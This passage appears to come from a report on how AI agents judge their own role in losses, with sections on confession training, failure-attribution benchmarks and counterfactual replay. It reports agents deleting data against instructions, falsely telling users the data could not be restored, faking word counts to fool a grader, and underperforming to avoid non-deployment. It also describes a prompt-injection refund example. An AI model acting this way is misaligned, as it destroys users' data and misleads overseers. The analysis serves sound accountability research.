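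The labels are also misleading in cases of overdetermination, where each of two faults is enough to make the answer wrong. Suppose the first program misses a table, and the second makes an arithmetic error that would have spoiled the answer even with the table. The label is "external" whatever the second program did. A model trained on such labels learns to judge that it did not cause the error whenever another's mistake would have been enough, even though its own mistake still counts as a cause under the NESS test.

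### What agents said after real losses

Agents that caused real losses have generally seemed to judge themselves harshly. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, had declared a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). The agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and admitted that it had run commands without permission, ignored his instructions and panicked when its queries came back empty.

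The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, he wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account.

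A similar mistake followed in November 2026. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. While he was away, the agent accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of notes, then left him a message saying that nobody could restore them. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces the message in Polish. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes a further admission by the agent: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

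Cross (2026) notes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Claude could not access Dropbox's version history. Claude may therefore have been right that it could not restore the files itself, but wrong to conclude that nobody could. Saying "I have no way to restore them" would have been accurate and would have encouraged Baude to look elsewhere.

In another incident, which Cross dates to September 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds despite instructions to change only a test copy. He says a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another, misled the agent about where the test copy ended. The project's owner would not learn to look for such links from an apology for carelessness.

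### Causal finding or apology?

Some of the causal claims in these apologies are well supported. The agents ran the deletion commands, the files disappeared, and nobody has suggested that another process was about to delete them. Baude's agent also wasn't just agreeing with an angry user, since it had admitted the deletion before he came back from lunch.

The remark about carelessness is different because the agent seems to have made it in reply to his anger. Language models are prone to sycophancy, meaning they tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Chen and colleagues cite research by Pan and colleagues showing that most models trained to follow instructions trust a user's claim over a conflicting claim in one of their own turns. If a user writes that the agent was reckless, the agent may therefore agree without examining whether it was. The tendency to blame the agent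 when the other party is human may also make it more likely to accept blame. An apology could still be sincere and accurate, but these tendencies make it weaker evidence that the agent was careless.

Like the PocketOS confession, these apologies leave out other conditions that the losses depended on. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving the rollback system and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. The first change implies that the loss depended partly on an agent in development having access to production data.

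Overstating the damage can cause further harm. If Lemkin had believed that all versions of the database were gone, he might have started to rebuild it by hand. A remorseful tone is not evidence that an agent has checked the backups, but it may make the agent's account of the damage seem especially trustworthy.

An operator could give several copies of an agent the same log and check whether they agree. In the preemption variant of the running incident, one copy could be told "You deleted our customer records", another could be told "The clean-up script deleted our customer records", and a third could be asked neutrally what happened. If the copies answer from the log, all three should conclude that the agent's command deleted the records and that the script found none left to delete. If their answers follow the accusations instead, the operator should not rely on any of them.

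An agent can blame itself after an accident and still be lenient when rating its own actions in an experiment. In the rating experiments, someone asked a neutral question about an action, usually with no visible damage. After the real losses, the damage was obvious and the user was upset. Models may lean towards whichever answer the conversation makes more natural, so an agent could be too lenient before a loss and too hard on itself afterwards.

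### What an agent can know about why it acted

An agent needs one kind of evidence to judge whether its command caused the loss and another to judge what caused it to send the command. For the first question, it can use the log and its knowledge of the database, as any outside reviewer could. The second question is about the model's internal workings, and the agent's main sources are its written reasoning, its explanation afterwards and perhaps some access to its earlier internal states.

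Written reasoning is helpful but not always accurate. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which the reasons a model wrote down differed from what its answer depended on. If the PocketOS agent had written "this volume belongs to staging" just before its request, that would be good evidence that the idea was present when it acted, but it would not prove that the agent would have stopped without that idea.

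An explanation given afterwards is weaker still, because the model produces it with information about the damage already in its context. The word "panic" in the Replit agent's explanation may be there only because a person would use it in such a story. The agent's explanation also attributes the deletion of the database to queries that came back empty. An investigator could confirm from the log that the empty results came first, but to find out whether they caused the deletion, the investigator would need to know what the agent would have done if the queries had returned data.

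Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell from a finished log whether part of an agent's history caused its failure or merely occurred alongside it. They propose returning the agent to its state before the decision, changing only the part of the history in question, and letting it continue. The agent has no memory of an alternative run in which its queries succeeded, so it has no advantage over an outside reader on this point.

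A model questioned in the same conversation in which it acted may have another advantage. Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that it can draw on the internal states it computed while acting, including ones it never put into words. They don't know how much this improves its self-reports. One test they propose is to compare a model's reports on its own conversations with its reports on another model's.

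Moving the log to a new conversation removes the bias from the model's own turn, but it also removes those internal states. A new conversation is probably better for questions about what happened and how risky it was, since the log contains most of the evidence. For questions about why the agent acted, it makes sense to ask in both the original conversation and a new one, and to treat disagreement as a sign that neither answer is reliable.

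Blame is difficult to judge from either an agent's behaviour or its own report. Bellot and colleagues showed that outsiders cannot establish from behaviour alone how much harm an AI system believes it is causing. Asking the agent does not settle the question, because nobody has shown that such reports reliably describe what the agent believed before it acted.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to make self-reports more honest through training. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the results of work by Manas Joglekar and colleagues, who trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

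During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it earned by cheating and gains another for the admission. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put false word counts after the sentences to fool the grader, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

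Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking then has the higher expected reward in the main answer. But if the model can show exactly how it cheated, the second grader may accept an honest confession more than half the time, which would give confessing a higher expected reward than repeating the lie. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both outputs. The model learned to fool it in the main answers, while its confessions became more accurate.

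Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model broke its instructions. If it had broken them in 20 per cent of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22 per cent of its violations (4.4 ÷ 20).

OpenAI found that most of the missed violations came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. Accidental deletions often involve this confusion. For example, an agent that mistakes real data for a test copy has no reason to report a violation until someone corrects it.

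Confessions measure whether a model followed its instructions, not whether it caused a harm. An agent that deletes customer records without first making a required copy should confess even if the company loses nothing. But if it destroyed the records while following all its instructions, it could honestly report full compliance.

Models may also confess to what they did without explaining why. In one test, a model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that training seemed to make its confessions worse on this test. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay below the limit. The researchers also warn that a model might answer questions honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

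One advantage of a confession over an apology to a user is that a system message requests it, so the model has no angry person to placate. But the model is still judging an answer from its own earlier turn, and Khullar and colleagues found that models were too lenient in that situation. They did not test the model OpenAI had trained to confess, and its training may reduce this bias.

A developer could extend confessions by asking what harm occurred, whether it would have happened without the agent's action and what else it depended on. But there would be less reason to expect honest answers. An agent that deliberately cheated knows it did and can point to the evidence. An agent that deleted records may not know whether a script would have deleted them five minutes later, and a plausible guess is as easy to write as the truth. The grader would need the script's code or a test run to check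 the answer.

### Preemption, overdetermination and omission

None of these studies tests whether agents can judge their own actions correctly in cases of preemption, overdetermination or omission. The real deletions had no known backup cause, so they don't test these cases either.

Researchers could use the running incident to test whether agents judge their own actions leniently. They could let an agent delete invented customer records in an isolated system, where a faulty script was due to delete them five minutes later. They would then ask the agent what caused the loss, once in the same conversation and once in a new one. In this preemption variant, a lenient agent could truthfully say that "the records would have been lost anyway." Its bias might appear only in how often it mentions the script, or in whether the script comes before its own command in the report. The researchers would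 therefore have to examine whole reports, not just yes-or-no verdicts.

The transaction variant would show whether an agent counts its own command as a cause when either deletion alone was enough to cause the harm. An agent that applies the NESS test to other programs and the but-for test to itself would be using a double standard, even though each test is defensible.

Testing how agents judge their omissions would need a different design, because the rating experiments put an action in the model's own turn, and an agent that ignored an alert may have left nothing there to rate. The researchers could instead show the agent two records in which the same alert arrives and no alarm is raised, one from its own session and one from another agent's, and test whether it identifies the omission equally often in both.

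## Checking a verdict by re-running the events

An operator who doubts an agent's account of a loss can sometimes test it. If engineers can restore the system to its state just before the agent acted, they can change one decision, run the system again and see whether the loss still happens. This is an executed counterfactual, a "what if" answered by running the system instead of reasoning from the log. It takes much more work than reading the log, so it is important to know how much can be established from the log alone.

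### Finding the failing step by reading

In failure attribution, a model reads the log of a failed run and names the step that made it fail. The best-known test, Who&When (2025), has 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The correct answer for each run is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. At first, the best method found the right step only about 14 per cent of the time, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026). That was little better than guessing. Random guesses on the same test scored 16 per cent on short logs and 6 per cent on long ones in *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

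Newer models do much better, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found when they prompted several commercial models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Better methods also help. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model map which steps used the results of which earlier steps before choosing the step at fault. In one of their examples, an agent retrieves a table of films, a second agent overlooks a film while comparing two lists, and the final answer is five instead of six. The wrong number appears in the last step, but the mistake happened earlier, in the comparison.

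The highest scores come from *Who&When Pro*, a newer test by Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026). They took successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to a chosen step, injected one error and kept the runs that failed. This gave them 12,326 failures in which they knew where the error was.

| Method | Who&When, short logs | Who&When, long logs | Who&When Pro, text runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 6% | 26% |
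| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 32% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | – |
| RECAST | 45% | 33% | 91% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 53% (both sets) | 53% (both sets) | 80% |

These scores are only roughly comparable. Judging by their percentages, GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus 4.8 appear to have been tested on only 63 short and 28 long logs. RECAST reached 91 per cent after training on other runs from Who&When Pro, so it may have learned what injected errors look like. Scores also depend on the set-up. When models received a whole log at once, they found 21 to 33 per cent of the injected errors in Jin and colleagues' experiments and 68 to 72 per cent in Deng and colleagues', which used different models and a different selection of runs.

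A high score on Who&When Pro is also weak evidence that a model can recognise overdetermination, where two errors were each enough to cause the failure, because each run has only one injected error.

Models may have more information about failures than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model, and it picked the right step in 48 per cent of the short logs. With the best prompt, the model itself picked the right step in 14 per cent. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples, which probably explains part of the gap.

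*Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that doesn't only read when it investigates a failed coding task, but can also run code and tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. Its best version agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, though the benefit of running code depended on the model. Weaker models tended to blame the task for failures that were the agent's fault. Even with a sandbox, a judge doesn't necessarily find out what the agent would have done from an earlier point.

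### Redrawing one decision

Shah's Causal Agent Replay does test this. In his example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful act, but it only carries out a decision made one step earlier. To find that decision, the method does the following:

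1. It restores what the agent had in front of it before a given step, including its instructions, its tools and all earlier messages.
2. It asks the same model to decide again, with nothing changed. Models choose partly at random, so the new decision may differ.
3. It lets the agent continue from there to the end, and repeats this many times.
4. It compares the share of bad outcomes with the original outcome and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.
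5. After doing this for every step, it picks the last step whose interval still excludes zero.

The right step to pick is the last one that still matters, which Shah calls the point of commitment. Even innocent earlier steps can seem to matter, because redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. For example, if the agent looks up the order again, it also gets a new chance to decide against the refund. Once the agent has decided to give the refund, redrawing the later steps rarely prevents it.

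Redrawing compares an agent's response only with other responses the same agent might give. Suppose the agent in the omission variant of the running incident ignores 99 out of 100 alerts. If engineers redraw its response to the alert about the faulty script, it will almost always stay silent and the company will lose its records again. Its silence will therefore appear to have had no effect.

Causal Agent Replay has other operations that avoid this. Engineers can force a particular action, such as raising the alarm, change a tool's result, edit earlier messages or substitute another model. *AgenTracer*, an earlier project that used replay to label failed runs, replaced the suspect action with a correct one. Both approaches require somebody to decide what the agent should have done, but comparing the agent's action with that alternative is more useful when the agent tends to repeat the same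 mistake.

### Where the chance of success falls

Re-running can also test whether the steps that readers pick out made any difference. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took 47 failed runs by a coding agent and restarted the agent many times from different points in each. They estimated the agent's chance of success at each point, V, as the share of restarts from there that succeeded. If V falls from one step to the next, that step lowered the agent's chance of success. Over a whole failed run, V falls from its starting value to zero, and this loss can be divided among the steps.

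In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in a plotting library. At the sixth step, it ran a file search that led it to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before the search, but in none of 32 from just after it. The search itself was harmless and would not look like a mistake to most readers.

Four OpenAI models then read the logs and named the first mistake in each. V did not fall at 66 per cent of the steps they named, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where V fell most. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. A human annotator reported one in only 1 of those runs, but V did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from that annotator's answers. A step can therefore look like a mistake in the log without lowering V. This also casts some doubt on tests whose answers come from people reading logs.

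The result that most complicates incident reports is that 30 of the 47 failures were gradual, with no single step accounting for half of the loss. Even with hundreds of restarts, the full procedure correctly identified the step with the largest fall only 28 per cent of the time in simulated repetitions. Shen and colleagues could more easily establish the point after which the agent had almost no chance of success, and they found one in every run. For a gradual failure, "by step 20 I could no longer have succeeded" may be a better answer than naming one fatal step.

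Restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting it where a judge had seen the first mistake lowered the rate by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the judges would also have interrupted runs that were going well.

Deleting a database is probably a more sudden failure than never fixing a bug. But the agent in the PocketOS case deleted the database because it had a false belief about what it was deleting, and such a belief can form over several steps.

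### Splitting the credit between two steps

When two steps interact, testing one at a time gives misleading results. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) criticizes single-step interventions in general for this reason. Shah addresses the problem with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors.

Suppose an agent takes two steps, both go wrong, and a loss follows. If we re-run either step, it has a 0.3 chance of going wrong again, regardless of what happened at the other. We can keep some steps as they were, re-run the rest, and find the probability of the loss.

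| Steps held as they were | Loss if both must go wrong | Loss if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3² = 0.09 | 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 |
| One of them | 0.30 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

To get the Shapley value, we start with neither step held, add them one at a time, and average how much each raises the probability of the loss over both orders. If both steps must go wrong for the loss to happen, the first one added raises the probability by 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 and the second by 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Each step is first in one order and second in the other, so each gets (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. The two shares add up to 0.91, which is the difference in the probability of the loss between holding both steps and redrawing both. Shah ran his program on an artificial case like this with a third, irrelevant step, and it estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

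If either step is enough to cause the loss, the first adds 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.245. The total is lower because redrawing both steps would still have led to the loss about half the time. But redrawing only one step while holding the other as it was changes nothing, so an investigator who tested the steps separately would clear both.

The point-of-commitment rule also does badly here. When either step alone is enough, redrawing the later one has no effect. Redrawing the earlier one has an effect of 0.49, because the later one is redrawn with it, so the rule selects only the earlier step. When both steps are needed, the effects are 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, and the rule selects only the later step. The two steps are equally important in both cases, but the verdict depends on their order.

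Unlike degrees of responsibility, Shapley shares add up to a fixed total. They take a lot of computation, and a reader has to know what the total represents. A share of 0.245 doesn't mean that the step was 24.5 per cent likely to have caused the loss.

### When a backup was ready

In the preemption variant, engineers might restore the customer database to its state at 01:59, withhold the agent's command and let everything else run as it did that night. The faulty script then deletes the records every time they repeat this. They have carried out the but-for test on a real system, and by that test the agent still did not cause the deletion.

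The opposite error is just as easy to make, because engineers usually re-run incidents in a sandbox, which may not include the company's scheduled jobs. If the script isn't there, the records survive when the agent's command is left out, and the engineers wrongly conclude that the records would have survived on the real night. Whoever reports a re-run should therefore say which other processes were running.

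To show that the agent's command caused the loss, the engineers have to re-run the events with the script deleting nothing, as actually happened. They let the script run but block its delete command. The records then survive when the agent sends no command and disappear when it does. This is the modified Halpern–Pearl test, carried out by intervening in a running system instead of in equations.

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture that would do this routinely for groups of agents, but they have not built it. An investigator first removes one agent's action and re-runs the events. If the harm still occurs, the investigator looks for the smallest set of other agents that, when held to what they actually did, makes the first agent's action matter. The investigator reports the size of this set along with the verdict. The size is 0 for an ordinary but-for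 cause and 1 for the agent in the preemption variant, counting the script as an agent. It would be 3 if three idle backups had been ready. The number measures how much redundancy hid the agent's effect, and Sardianos and colleagues insist that it is not a degree of responsibility.

They are most worried about what they call attribution laundering, in which agents spread a harmful act among themselves so that removing any one of them changes nothing. To detect it, they compare the effect of removing all the agents, v(all), with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

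ρ = (v(all) − Σ v(each)) / v(all)

If ρ is close to 1, the agents made a difference together but not individually. If it is 0 or less, single agents could have prevented the harm. The measures below are for the running example, with the script again counted as an agent.

| Variant | Effect of removing the agent's action | Others held fixed | ρ | Shapley shares (agent, script) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
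| Preemption | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| One transaction | 0 | No set works | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Agent removes the lock, script deletes | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The Shapley shares are the same in all three rows, so in the preemption variant the script gets half the blame for the loss although it deleted nothing. The calculation depends only on whether the records survive, and by that measure preemption and overdetermination are identical. Sardianos and colleagues would use these shares to apportion responsibility. An agent that reported them for the preemption variant without adding that the script found no records would be assigning half of its own responsibility to the script.

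Holding others' actions fixed works only for backups that stayed idle. In the transaction variant, the script did delete the records, so holding its actions fixed keeps them deleted, and a search for single causes finds none. Sardianos and colleagues would report this result as "no cause found" among sets up to the size searched, and say it must never count as exoneration. The investigator can then tell from the value of ρ that the agent and the script should be tested together. That value alone is not evidence of concealment, since engineers have good reasons to build redundant systems.

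In their design, investigators try to explain an agent's account of its own conduct but never treat it as evidence of a cause. That seems right, and a re-run also helps because self-attribution bias cannot change whether the records survive in it. But the bias could still affect the result if the agent chose which processes to include and what to hold fixed.

### Whether the restored run is the same run

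A re-run is good evidence only if the restored system behaves as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from a benchmark for agents. They replaced the model with fixed rules for choosing the next action to keep the test simple, and made the tools fail at random in 5 or 20 per cent of calls. They then restored each state without changing anything and compared the resulting run with the original.

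Although the restored data were identical byte for byte, the runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. A computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed sequence, and the snapshot did not record the original run's position in that sequence. The restored runs therefore drew different numbers, so different calls failed. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 runs matched the original at both rates.

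Comparing copies restored from the same snapshot would have missed the problem, because all five started from the same wrong position and always matched. Comparing final grades would have missed it too, because the rules required retrying a failed call until it worked, so the grades never differed. Only a comparison with the original run, or with one rebuilt by repeating every recorded step, revealed the difference.

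The consequences could be worse in an incident. Suppose the faulty script crashes on some nights but would have worked on the night of the incident. If it happens to crash in the re-run, the records survive without the agent's command, and the engineers wrongly conclude that the records were lost only because of that command. Restoring the position in the random sequence sometimes helps, but if the agent sends one fewer command than it did originally, every later draw from a shared sequence may go to a different call. Shah has not solved this problem for language models, whose conversations quickly diverge after a change.

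Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how often an unchanged re-run matches the original, and they found no earlier replay method that reported this using the measurement its conclusions need. Shen and colleagues come fairly close. They repeated every recorded command, compared the output and changed files with the log, and discarded any run that didn't match. They could rebuild 70 of 94 runs. The others had printed values that vary from one run to the next. Discarding those runs is sensible, but an investigator who must explain one particular incident can't switch to one that is easier to replay.

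A model's replies are harder to reproduce than the behavior of the system around it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a commercially hosted model identical requests with the same seed, and none of four comparable pairs of replies matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Hosted models vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, partly because the arithmetic changes slightly with how many requests the provider processes together. Investigators therefore have to compare the results of many re-runs of a hosted model instead of looking for one exact repetition. If the provider has since replaced the model, even many re-runs may not help, and Sardianos and colleagues would then make no causal claim.

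### Actions that nobody can repeat

An agent shouldn't email a customer again or repeat a payment to check a verdict, because these actions have real effects. Shah's method excludes real tools with side effects and uses imitations instead. Sardianos and colleagues would replay the responses in the log, which is safe, but the log contains answers only to the requests the agent originally made. If the agent's decision changes in the re-run, it may make different requests. In a small trial by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of the 56 calls that a model made during re-runs had no corresponding call in the original run.

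Replaying recorded responses can also change which causal test the re-run performs. On the night of the incident, the script queried the database for records and found none. If engineers withhold the agent's command but the replay program still returns that recorded response, the script deletes nothing and the records survive. The program has then held fixed the fact that the script deleted nothing, even though nobody chose to do so. The result is correct for the modified Halpern–Pearl test but wrong for the but-for test, and engineers who don't notice may wrongly report that the records would have survived without the agent.

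When an agent failed to act, the effect of acting often depends on how a person would have responded. Engineers can make the agent raise an alarm in the sandbox, but they can't reproduce the response of a colleague who was asleep at the time. They have to assume one, perhaps based on how quickly that colleague answered earlier alarms, and they should state the assumption in the report.

The harm may also have destroyed the data needed for a re-run. After the PocketOS deletion, the newest copy that Crane could recover at first was three months old. A company in that position could fill a test database with invented records, which would be enough to check what the delete request does, but perhaps not why the agent sent it. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want operators to decide before deployment what they will record, and to publish that decision. An investigator can then tell whether missing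 evidence was lost or never collected.

### The cost of re-running

Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts for each failed run, or 15,576 in all. They used about 55 of the 331 only to test the judges' answers. A version of the search with fewer restarts cut the remaining 276 to 147, but it found the step where V fell most in 16 per cent of simulated repetitions, compared with 28 per cent for the full version. Starting the search at the step a judge had named saved very few restarts, because V rarely fell much there.

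Testing interactions between steps takes more re-runs. A 20-step run has more than a million combinations of steps, so Shah's program samples them instead of trying them all. Holding other agents fixed also takes many re-runs. With ten other agents, there are 56 ways to hold at most two of them fixed, so re-running each 30 times would take 1,680 re-runs per suspect.

An agent needs far fewer re-runs to check a single disputed verdict. If chance affects the outcome, a few dozen re-runs with the command and a few dozen without it will reveal a large effect but not a small one. If the database and the script behave the same way every time, the preemption variant takes only three re-runs. In the first, the engineers withhold the agent's command, and the records are still lost. In the second, they also block the script's deletion, and the records survive. In the third, they keep the command and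 remove the script, and the records are lost at 02:00.
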